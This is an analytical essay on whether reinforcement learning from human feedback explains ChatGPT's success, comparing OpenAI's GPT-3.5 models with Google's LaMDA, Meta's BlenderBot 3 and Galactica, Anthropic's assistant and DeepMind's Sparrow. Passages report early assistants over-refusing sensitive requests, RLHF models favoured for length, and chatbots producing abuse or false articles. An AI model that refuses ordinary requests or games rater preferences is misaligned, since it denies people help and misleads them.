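Text-davinci-003 was better at following instructions than its predecessors. *SemScore* (2024) uses human ratings to rank models on the 252 instructions from Wang and colleagues' evaluation, and places text-davinci-003 directly above text-davinci-002, followed by text-davinci-001. The ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, so the improvement from 001 to 002, which kept the same training method but changed the base model, could be larger or smaller than the improvement from 002 to 003, which came with the move to PPO.

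Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-003 with an older model. Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and was advertising its own testing software, so it had reasons to find an improvement. In the first test, both models classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labelled examples in the prompt, the older model was right 91.6% of the time and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance.

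Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002, and about as high as text-davinci-002 did with examples. So PPO hardly changed what the model could do when a skilled user wrote the prompt, but it greatly improved the results for unskilled users, who made up most of ChatGPT's public.

Scale AI's judges also compared 100 explanations of the models' classifications and preferred text-davinci-003's about 75% of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 had been given an example to work from. Asked for a rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-003 wrote neat but sugary couplets, while text-davinci-002's lines mostly didn't rhyme. Text-davinci-003 also came closer to iambic pentameter when asked for it, whereas text-davinci-002 ignored the request.

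The outputs of text-davinci-003 were also about 65% longer than those of text-davinci-002 for the same prompts. When Scale AI asked for a one-sentence summary of a Wikipedia introduction, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale AI thought the extra text usually contained something useful. But a judge who reads two answers side by side may favor the longer one, so part of the 75% could reflect length.

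The gains largely disappear on conventional tests of language understanding. Across 21 datasets, OpenAI's models did not improve steadily from one release to the next, especially after the company introduced RLHF. This is consistent with the few-shot Yelp result and with GPT-4's exam scores, which RLHF barely changed.

Christiano summed up the head-to-head comparisons he had seen as "real but modest effects". That overstates the effect on classification with a good prompt and seems to understate the effect on explanations and verse.

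Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI said in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time of training, so text-davinci-003 may owe some of its lead to eight months of additional data. Wang and colleagues avoided drawing conclusions from the newer models because those models used more data or different algorithms. FeedME's training data may also have included RLHF output, which would understate RLHF's effect by making text-davinci-002 better than it would have been without RLHF. These two biases might cancel out, but nobody outside OpenAI has the information to check. All these tests used single requests, so none of them measured how well either model kept up a conversation or coped with users trying to make it misbehave.

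### What people did with the API

The API's customers mainly wanted a component for their own products. According to *Sam Altman*, the AI Corner newsletter's summary of Altman's recollections, paying customers used GPT-3 mostly for marketing copy, such as cheap text for web pages. OpenAI hadn't pitched any of these models to the general public, and since it didn't disclose the new base model, newspapers had no "GPT-3.5" launch to cover.

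Developers also used the API to chat with the model. Altman wrote that OpenAI had watched people in the Playground and knew they "were really enjoying talking to the model", as Fast Company Middle East quotes him. This is good evidence that conversation with the pre-ChatGPT models already appealed to people who knew how to start one.

Altman later said that OpenAI had the model for ChatGPT in its API for "10 months or something" before it made ChatGPT, and that he had expected somebody else to build a chat product on it. He said OpenAI kept telling people that users wanted to interact with these models through dialogue, but nobody quite built that product, although "the pieces were there for a while".

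His account needs some correcting. In late January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, the default model was text-davinci-001, which was still based on GPT-3. According to Find AI List, a directory of models, the first FeedME model based on GPT-3.5 came out in March, about eight and a half months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself used a different model, which OpenAI had trained on dialogues.

Altman's surprise that nobody built a chatbot is also a little odd, because OpenAI's rules had long prohibited most of the interesting ones. A startup that offered the public an open-ended companion or assistant risked losing access to the API. So the fact that nobody built a popular chatbot on text-davinci-002 doesn't show that the model was unfit for one, or that a chat page was hard to think of.

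### Was it the interface?

ChatGPT had a chat page and RLHF, while text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model offered earlier in OpenAI's API, had neither. Schmidt concluded in his lecture that "User interface is key!" because GPT-3.5 didn't take off in the API but did once OpenAI put it behind a chat page. The same comparison could also support the view that RLHF was decisive.

Two other products would have distinguished between these explanations. One is text-davinci-002 on a free chat page, which OpenAI never offered. The other, an RLHF model in the API without a chat page, existed for only two days. That is too short a time to infer anything about public demand, particularly as OpenAI's announcement email went to existing customers and described text-davinci-003 as a better writer that could handle more complex instructions.

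ChatGPT's interface also made it easier to hold a conversation with the model. OpenAI describes the original API, launched in June 2020, as a freeform text prompt. The Playground worked the same way, with the user typing into a box and the model continuing the text. To hold a conversation, users had to lay out the text as a dialogue and keep the model from writing both sides. ChatGPT did this automatically. OpenAI added a chat format to the API in March 2023, and by July it accounted for 97% of the API's GPT usage. Developers evidently liked the format, although the models that came with it were also cheaper.

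Price could explain some of the difference. Find AI List gives an undated price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for text-davinci-002. The API had no memory, so a conversation program had to resend the whole exchange at every turn. If each question and answer together add 200 tokens, a ten-question conversation uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens, which costs 22 cents. That price would deter few people who badly wanted a chatbot. Having to open a developer account would deter many more who didn't yet know whether they wanted one, and almost nobody would share a link to a sign-up form for programmers.

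People who worked on ChatGPT think the chat page explains only part of its advantage over GPT-3.5 in the API. Schulman told Patel that the RL-trained model released shortly before ChatGPT, evidently text-davinci-003, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat wrapper. But that model, though good at writing and poetry, was worse at facts and at knowing its own limitations. He attributed some of ChatGPT's advantage to training on dialogue. Labellers had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk but found it hard to say what it meant to complete a text helpfully, and the model trained on dialogue had a more coherent personality.

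On this account, OpenAI trained the model for chat as well as giving it a chat interface, and adding a chat page to text-davinci-002 would have produced a noticeably worse product. But dialogue training is distinct from RLHF, and OpenAI could have used the same format for demonstrations or for FeedME. ChatGPT's superiority in conversation is therefore not by itself evidence that reinforcement learning mattered. When Altman credited RLHF and the interface, he didn't mention the format of the training data.

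The muted reception of text-davinci-002 may also be less informative than it looks, because ChatGPT's first reception was muted too. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that OpenAI had tried the chat model on 30 or 40 friends and family members before the launch, and that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". These testers had both the conversational model and a way to chat with it, so if OpenAI had stopped there, people could now cite their reaction as proof that a chat interface and RLHF together were not enough. The reaction of a few dozen acquaintances did not predict how millions of strangers would respond, and the reaction of a few thousand developers looking for a component to build into their software might have been no better a predictor.

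## Google's and Meta's chatbots before ChatGPT

OpenAI never put text-davinci-002 on a free chat page, so its use through the API doesn't show whether the public would have liked a chatbot trained without reinforcement learning. Google and Meta had both built such chatbots. Google kept its own mostly inside the company, while Meta opened one to the American public in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. Neither company's chatbots started a boom. Meta also released Galactica, a language model for science, about two weeks before ChatGPT, and had to withdraw its public demo within days.

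| Model | Published | Parameters | Training after pretraining | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | None | Google staff |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | 137 billion | Supervised, using human ratings | Google staff, later a few outsiders |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | 175 billion | Supervised, using human corrections | Adults in the US |
| Galactica | November 2022 | 120 billion | None | Anyone, for a few days |

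### From Meena to LaMDA

Google trained its chatbot Meena to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had people chat with Meena about anything they liked. Crowdworkers then judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, while an enthusiastic remark about Roger Federer meets both criteria. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best older chatbot. Versions of Meena that predicted text better also conversed better, so the researchers thought better prediction alone might bring a chatbot close to the human score.

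Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in 2021. The largest version was about 50 times the size of Meena, and half of its pretraining text came from conversations on public forums. Pretraining it took 13% more computation than pretraining GPT-3. But Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found in *LaMDA* that size alone did little to improve some of the qualities they wanted. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the share of safe replies only from 84.8% to 88.0%, so they used human ratings to improve the model further.

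### Ratings without reinforcement learning

Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on topics of their choice. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific, and interesting, and Google used the majority judgment on each quality. Google also collected safety ratings from another 8,000 conversations. In some of these, crowdworkers tried to provoke replies that broke Google's rules against things like harmful suggestions and unfair bias.

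Google then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict the ratings. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "interesting", and the rating. The model learned to predict only the rating. The same network could therefore write replies and score them.

When a user types a message, LaMDA writes several candidate replies and discards any that its safety score puts below a threshold. It ranks the others by

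$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and shows the user the winner. Suppose the user is thinking of buying a hamster. (The replies and probabilities here are invented.) "That's nice" might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.02, for a total of 2.97. A warning that hamsters run on their wheels at three in the morning might have 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50, for a total of 4.10, so LaMDA would choose it. A joke about feeding the hamster to a python might score higher still, but the safety filter would probably have removed it already.

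Google also used the scores to select training data. It ran LaMDA's classifiers on 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining text, then fine-tuned the model on the 800,000 turns rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. This resembles FeedME, except that people on the internet had written the replies and a model had picked the good ones.

To make LaMDA's replies more accurate, Google gave it access to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and had crowdworkers check the claims in its replies and rewrite those that were wrong or unsupported. It then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate both the searches and the rewriting. If a draft reply gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the model can look it up, find that he is 35 and correct the reply before the user sees it. John Schulman thought that repeated human editing of a model's own writing could have achieved much of what reinforcement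 learning did at OpenAI, and Google was already doing some of this editing.

LaMDA had most of the parts of RLHF, but not the reinforcement learning. People rated its replies, though one at a time rather than by comparing them, and Google trained a model to predict the ratings. Google then used the predicted ratings to choose among replies LaMDA had already generated.

How much that matters depends on how often the model writes a good reply. Suppose one reply in ten is good and the classifiers always identify it. With 16 candidates, the number Google used for the untuned model, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If only one reply in a hundred is good, the chance is 15%. Reinforcement learning can make such rare replies common, because training generates many thousands of replies, which gives it more chances to find them. Choosing among candidates also takes a lot of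 computation, since the model has to write many replies for every one it shows.

### How much LaMDA improved

Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the 137B model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning for quality and safety, and after fact-checking was added. Of the replies that make claims about the world, "Grounded" is the percentage whose claims a known source supports. "Informative" is the percentage of all replies that contain such supported claims.

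| Measure (%) | Untuned | Quality and safety tuning | Full LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informative | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

The smallest LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, beat the untuned 137B model on every measure except groundedness, although its lead was tiny on two. OpenAI got a very similar result with the 1.3B InstructGPT, but Google did it without reinforcement learning.

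Google also tested LaMDA in two roles: speaking as Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, and recommending music. Crowdworkers found 65% of its Everest replies helpful, compared with 18% for the untuned model, and 57% of its music replies, compared with 31%. Both models received the same short introduction to each role. These large gains came from ratings and corrections equal in size to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

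None of this shows how LaMDA would have done against an RLHF model. Thoppilan and colleagues compared it with its own untuned versions and with crowdworkers, whom they call a possibly weak baseline. Their yes-or-no ratings also can't be converted into the win rates OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. Several weeks after ChatGPT came out, Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023) still treated as an open question how LaMDA's supervised safety training compared with the mix of supervised training and RLHF in DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

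### Why Google held back

In 2022 the public heard a good deal about LaMDA but could not use it. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that it was conscious, and Google fired him (Fraga 2026, *Blake Lemoine*). LaMDA had made a very strong impression on at least one experienced user without RLHF.

In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of outsiders use AI Test Kitchen, an app in which they could try LaMDA on three narrow activities, one of which was a conversation restricted to dogs. Users had little chance to discover what else the model could do, so their reaction is almost no evidence of how well an open-ended LaMDA would have done.

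Google's executives and engineers have since given several reasons for the caution. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the one that most favors RLHF. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he told the podcaster John Collison that the model still gave answers that might be dangerous or inconsistent, and that it hadn't had enough RLHF. If he is right, RLHF mattered to the boom partly because it made a company willing to launch at all, which comparing models' answers would not show.

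But Pichai was answering the charge that Google had missed its chance, so he had reason to credit prudence rather than admit poor judgement. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI division, was more critical of the company in an interview that circulated in August 2026. He recalled that employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with an internal chatbot over lunch. Google held the chatbot to the standard of a search engine, which should ideally be right every time, and it made too many mistakes. Mint's *Despite creating AI chatbot LMChat before OpenAI's ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that Google "didn't quite appreciate how useful they could be" for things nobody would ask a search engine to do, such as writing a note or summarising a document. He also said that the chatbot was sometimes offensive (Singh, 2026, *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release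 it because*).

Thibault Sottiaux, who worked on the project and now leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, says the chatbot Dean meant was called LMChat and was practically ChatGPT a year early. Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*, reports Sottiaux as saying that Google was too nervous to release it and had barred DeepMind, its AI laboratory, from launching products that might damage Google's business. The obvious danger was to Search. Sottiaux now works for a competitor. None of these accounts explains how Google trained LMChat, so it can't count as a chatbot without RLHF.

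More RLHF would have dealt with only some of these problems. It could have made offensive replies rarer, if Google had trained for that. It would probably have helped less with factual errors, which ChatGPT also made often. In one published conversation, LaMDA correctly explained that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the Moon, then claimed a few replies later that he had brought back Moon rocks. A more useful chatbot would also have been a bigger threat to Search.

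Dean's remark that Google underrated the chatbot's uses is the most believable part of all this, because it reflects badly on him and his colleagues. It also suggests that Google could have launched sooner with the technology it had. According to Jay, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, similarly says in a biography that OpenAI made no revolutionary innovation, and that many people already understood the power of language models but Sam Altman was bold enough to release one.

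### Meta's public releases

Meta was much less cautious. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a chatbot that any adult in the United States could use on a free web page. The page looked like a text-messaging app, and users could give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. The model could search the internet and remember facts about the user from earlier in the conversation.

Meta built BlenderBot 3 by fine-tuning OPT-175B, its openly available counterpart to GPT-3, on many public dialogue and question-answering datasets. It added data from people who had talked to earlier models and corrected their mistakes, for instance by suggesting a better search query or reply. If a separate safety classifier flagged either the user's message or the bot's reply, the bot changed the subject.

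Before the launch, Meta tested several ways of learning from feedback, none of which used reinforcement learning, on the smaller BlenderBot 2, which gave good replies 33.2% of the time. Choosing among candidate replies using good-or-bad ratings raised this to 36.1%. Imitating people's corrected replies raised it to 40.3%, and imitating corrections to each step, including the searches, to 42.0%. The best method combined these step-by-step corrections with ratings that steered the choice of each word, and reached 47.0%. Meta trained BlenderBot 3 on the step-by-step corrections, and it gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B with a few-shot prompt.

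The public showed little interest. Meta ran a small advertising campaign to attract the first users, who liked 4% of the large model's first 9,197 messages and disliked 3%. Their most common complaint was that the bot had gone off topic or ignored them. They flagged only 0.16% of messages as rude or inappropriate, but some of the press coverage was about the bot's unflattering remarks on Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Large companies had reason to fear such coverage, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to post abuse.

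Galactica ended worse. Meta trained it on 106 billion tokens of scientific text, including 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) mixed some questions and tasks into the pretraining data so that the model would work without further training, and left instruction tuning for later. They hoped it would write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, and become a new way to access scientific knowledge.

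Users quickly got Meta's Galactica to write false articles that looked like real science, and Meta withdrew the demo. A model trained to continue scientific documents will also continue one on a nonsensical subject, because nothing in its training rewards it for objecting. RLHF might have taught Galactica to object more often. But ChatGPT also invented facts and references, and OpenAI kept it online, so falsehoods alone didn't force a company to withdraw a language model in late 2022. Galactica's were more embarrassing because Meta had offered it to scientists as a source of knowledge.

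### Weaker models and small talk

BlenderBot 3 had the chat page and free access that people often credit for ChatGPT's success, but its base model, OPT-175B, was much weaker than ChatGPT's. The best evidence comes from the Galactica paper, in which Taylor and colleagues tested whether several models could write out 434 well-known equations from their names. OPT-175B got 8.9% right and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 49.0%. The researchers wanted Galactica to look good, but that gave them no reason to favor OpenAI's model over Meta's.

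FeedME may explain some of the gap, since text-davinci-002 was trained with it and OPT had no fine-tuning, but it probably doesn't explain much. In the test, the model has to finish a sentence with an equation, and base models are trained to continue text. OPT also did badly when it had examples to follow. With five in the prompt, it scored 26.7% on four-option multiple-choice mathematics questions, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

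A weak base model is a less convincing explanation for LaMDA, which was trained with more computing power than GPT-3. LaMDA could hold a conversation, write a short Python program and give a recipe for key lime pie. It may still have been weaker than GPT-3.5.

Like the other chatbots, LaMDA was built for goals that had little to do with getting work done. Judges scored Meena's replies on whether they were sensible and specific, and LaMDA's also on whether they were interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues show LaMDA chatting in character as a Weddell seal. BlenderBot 3 learned from datasets in which people discuss their hobbies or play characters in a medieval fantasy game, and Shuster and colleagues show it talking about hamsters and impersonating animals. InstructGPT's labellers, by contrast, wrote and ranked answers to requests from customers who wanted something done.

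This difference could have mattered as much as reinforcement learning. If raters reward charm, RLHF will make a chatbot more charming, but it won't teach it to fix a spreadsheet formula. OpenAI had learned from its customers what people wanted from a language model, and it could have used that information in supervised training too. This explanation fits Dean's recollection that Google hadn't appreciated the uses outside search. It applies less well to some of Meta's work, because BlenderBot 3 was tested partly on helping people with about 1,000 different tasks. More than a third of its replies on those tasks weren't good.

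### Which comes closest to a fair test?

A fair test of RLHF's importance to ChatGPT would be to offer the public a free chat page running a strong model that was trained to be useful, but without reinforcement learning. LaMDA had the most suitable training. If Google had opened it to everyone in early 2022, its success or failure would have been far more informative than any comparison of win rates. Because Google didn't, we can learn from LaMDA how much human ratings can improve a chatbot without reinforcement learning, but not whether the result would have been popular.

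BlenderBot 3 comes closest to a test of popularity, because the public could use it. Its failure is good evidence that a free chat page and a model of GPT-3's size were not enough to make a chatbot popular, but only weak evidence that the lack of RLHF was the reason, because BlenderBot 3 also differed from ChatGPT in its base model, training data and safety filter.

One of Meta's own experiments suggests that some of the quality its chatbot lacked had nothing to do with reinforcement learning. Shuster and colleagues asked judges to compare BlenderBot 3 with text-davinci-002, the FeedME model, which was trained without reinforcement learning, on questions about recent news. BlenderBot 3 had a large advantage because it could search the internet and text-davinci-002 could not. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answers more up to date 82% of the time and more specific 76% of the time. But they rated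 the two models about equally true and interesting, and found text-davinci-002's answers more sensible 57% of the time, partly because it more often replied that it didn't know about the news in question.

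## Anthropic, DeepMind and the chance that RLHF would have come anyway

LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 learned from people's ratings and corrections without reinforcement learning. In 2022 the start-up Anthropic and Google's laboratory DeepMind each built a chatbot using full RLHF, and both published their results before ChatGPT came out. If the two teams arrived at RLHF independently, it would have come not much later without OpenAI's early research. But people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI helped to build both chatbots, so they may have brought the method with them.

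### From backflips to summaries

Researchers were training machines on human preferences before OpenAI existed. By 2012, Akrour and colleagues had an algorithm that learned a reward from people's preferences and then optimized it, but it handled only small problems and relied on handwritten features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same basic approach with deep neural networks, which made it work on Atari games and more complicated simulated robots.

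"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes experiments in which contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better behavior. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on its scores. Contractors needed only three to five seconds per pair, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Three of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, so DeepMind knew the method from the start.

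Christiano recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He had planned to use simulated feedback, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried the method on an older type of language model, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, more convinced that language models were the right thing to work on, and in 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune them.

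That team's first result appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After training on only 5,000 human comparisons per style, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text, perhaps because labellers used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the text.

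Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with the labellers and used larger models. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. By the log-odds method, the small RLHF model would beat the large supervised one about 67% of the time. This overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. The extra length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

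Christiano thought the method now looked ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it, which produced InstructGPT. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over the original team when Christiano left. By September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, any laboratory could read that RLHF had improved results on a language task more than a tenfold increase in model size had. OpenAI also published about 65,000 of the labellers' comparisons.

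### Question answering and chatbots, 2021–2022

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Contractors provided demonstrations and comparisons. The model supported its answers with excerpts from web pages, so raters could check claims without doing their own research. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also supported its answers with excerpts, and DeepMind trained a reward model for it on people's preferences between answers.

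In December 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described a general assistant they had made by prompting a language model with sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. They could also train a model to behave as though the prompt were always there, which they called context distillation. This gave Anthropic a usable assistant without RLHF, and the company used it to start collecting preference data.

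*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) added RLHF the following April. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about any task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from it. In a separate exercise, they tried to make the model say something harmful and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the model roughly once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new version, so that the reward model would learn to tell good replies from slightly better ones.

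Anthropic also hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, they didn't fine-tune on human-written responses first, so the assistant's improvement over the distilled model came from preference data and reinforcement learning.

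They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is unhelpful and a helpful answer can be dangerous. Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than helping, because the model only has to recognize a harmful request. The harmlessness data added to the problem because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so their conversations contained almost no examples of a thoughtful answer to a bad request. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

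In September 2022, DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). The researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not threatening anyone and not offering financial advice. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in other conversations tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule. The researchers trained reward models on the judgements from both tasks and combined the models' scores in reinforcement learning. When answering a user, Sparrow also wrote eight candidate replies, four of them using Google Search results, and showed the one that the reward models scored highest.

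Raters preferred Sparrow's replies more often than those of versions that relied on prompting, on choosing among candidates or on supervised training alone. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 57% for a supervised version that didn't choose among candidates. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Glaese and colleagues found the same conflict as Anthropic, in that rewarding only raters' preferences made the model more popular but also more likely to break the rules.

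### The assistant Anthropic kept closed

Anthropic therefore had a working RLHF chatbot at least seven months before ChatGPT. In January 2023, Hugging Face still listed Anthropic's assistant as closed to the public, and said that Claude, later the company's main product, was developed from it. Anthropic must have had some idea of the commercial appeal, since Bai and colleagues wrote that models trained this way were likely to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than plain ones.

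The closed assistant shows that OpenAI wasn't the only company that could have launched an RLHF chatbot in 2022. The assistant's model had fewer than a third of GPT-3's parameters, so it might have impressed people less than ChatGPT did. But if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, someone else would probably have released an RLHF chatbot to the public before long. That chatbot might not have existed without OpenAI's earlier research, though.

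### Shared staff and ideas

Christiano argued, mostly from incentives, that RLHF was bound to come. He said his team worked on it before it mattered commercially, and somebody else would have done so once it did. Habryka replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he didn't count because it had "in substantial parts the same employees". He said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams with no direct connection to Christiano or his opinions.

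Habryka overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, which had appeared four months before he wrote. But neither Sparrow nor Anthropic's assistant was independent of OpenAI. Irving, one of Sparrow's three supervisors, had started OpenAI's language-model team. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had co-written both the 2017 paper that introduced the method and the 2019 one, and eight of the assistant paper's 31 authors had co-written the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind's record before Sparrow also supports Habryka's view. Half of the 2017 paper's authors worked at DeepMind that year, yet GopherCite and Sparrow appeared only in 2022.

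Because of this overlap, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind don't count as three separate inventors of RLHF. Whether the overlap also means RLHF depended on OpenAI's early work is a matter of which researchers we imagine not working on it. If Christiano alone had done something else in 2017, Irving, Amodei and Brown would still have been there, and Irving was already the most enthusiastic about language models. Someone in that group would probably have built RLHF fairly soon. But Habryka was arguing about whether people worried about AI safety should have worked on RLHF at all, and Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow are little evidence of what would have happened if the whole group had stayed away.

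### What other groups had done

Research by people outside that circle is a better test, and there was quite a lot of it. Stiennon and colleagues cite earlier work that used human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation, story generation and several other language tasks. The examples below come from their survey of the field and the one by Ziegler and colleagues.

| Researchers | Task | Use of human feedback | Reinforcement learning? |
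|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Translation | Learned a reward from human evaluations | Yes |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Dialogue | Used preferences implicit in conversations | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | Learned a reward from ratings of about 2,500 summaries | Yes |
| Yi and colleagues, 2019 | Dialogue | Learned a reward from people | No, supervised |
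| Hancock and colleagues, 2019 | Dialogue | Asked people what the chatbot should have said | No, supervised |

The work of Böhm and colleagues is the strongest evidence for Christiano's view. Their method was RLHF, and Ziegler and colleagues call it concurrent with their own work. People preferred its summaries to those of a model trained on ROUGE, an automatic score for overlap with a reference summary. OpenAI also borrowed from outside researchers. Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, which OpenAI later used for InstructGPT.

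None of these groups is fully independent, because they could have read the public 2017 paper. But Habryka's reply doesn't apply to them, because he objected to shared staff and opinions, and it is hard to stop published ideas from spreading.

The outsiders lacked scale. Ziegler and colleagues write that Böhm and colleagues studied one summarization dataset more closely, while OpenAI used more tasks, more data and larger models. Facebook, now Meta, where Hancock and colleagues did their work, had the resources to do the same but trained its chatbots to imitate people's corrections instead. It was still doing so when it released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, five months after the InstructGPT paper. Google had not used reinforcement learning for LaMDA either.

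Habryka could point out that Google and Meta were rich and had everything they needed to use RLHF, including a published method in Meta's case, but still didn't use it. Christiano could answer that they may have thought their cruder alternatives worked just as well. The two companies' choices are therefore evidence against the idea that everyone would have adopted RLHF by 2022, but much weaker evidence against the idea that somebody would have.

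### Would Schulman have built it?

Christiano's most specific argument concerns Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and was lead author of the paper that introduced PPO. According to Christiano, Schulman turned to language models because GPT-3 had done so much better than other approaches, and he would have turned to them without RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

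OpenAI would plausibly have developed RLHF for language models anyway. By late 2020, it had a strong language model that was bad at following instructions, customers who wanted it to follow them, and a leading expert on reinforcement learning who was looking for something to do with language models. Someone there would very likely have thought of combining these. They would also have chosen the same algorithm.

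Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and wouldn't have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Neither offered evidence beyond his impression of Schulman. Their disagreement is also about a scenario where people try to talk Schulman out of the work, rather than one where they just don't do the earlier research.

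Schulman's work on WebGPT wasn't independent of Christiano, which is more awkward for Christiano's argument. *WebGPT* lists Schulman as its last author, and its acknowledgements thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project and Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, who had both worked on the summarization paper, were also authors. So when Schulman moved into human feedback, he had an idea from Christiano, colleagues who had already done RLHF, and a tested method. He might well have taken up RLHF without them, but WebGPT doesn't show how quickly.

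Christiano also had a reason to play down his influence, because he was answering the charge that he had sped up dangerous technology. But he knew the people and the work far better than Habryka did, and his claim about Schulman fits what OpenAI needed at the time.

### How long a delay?

The shortest plausible delay to ChatGPT is zero. OpenAI had RLHF working well on summaries 26 months before the launch, but the GPT-3.5 model underneath ChatGPT didn't finish training until early 2022. If Schulman's team had started on RLHF from scratch after GPT-3 and caught up by late 2022, the launch date might not have changed.

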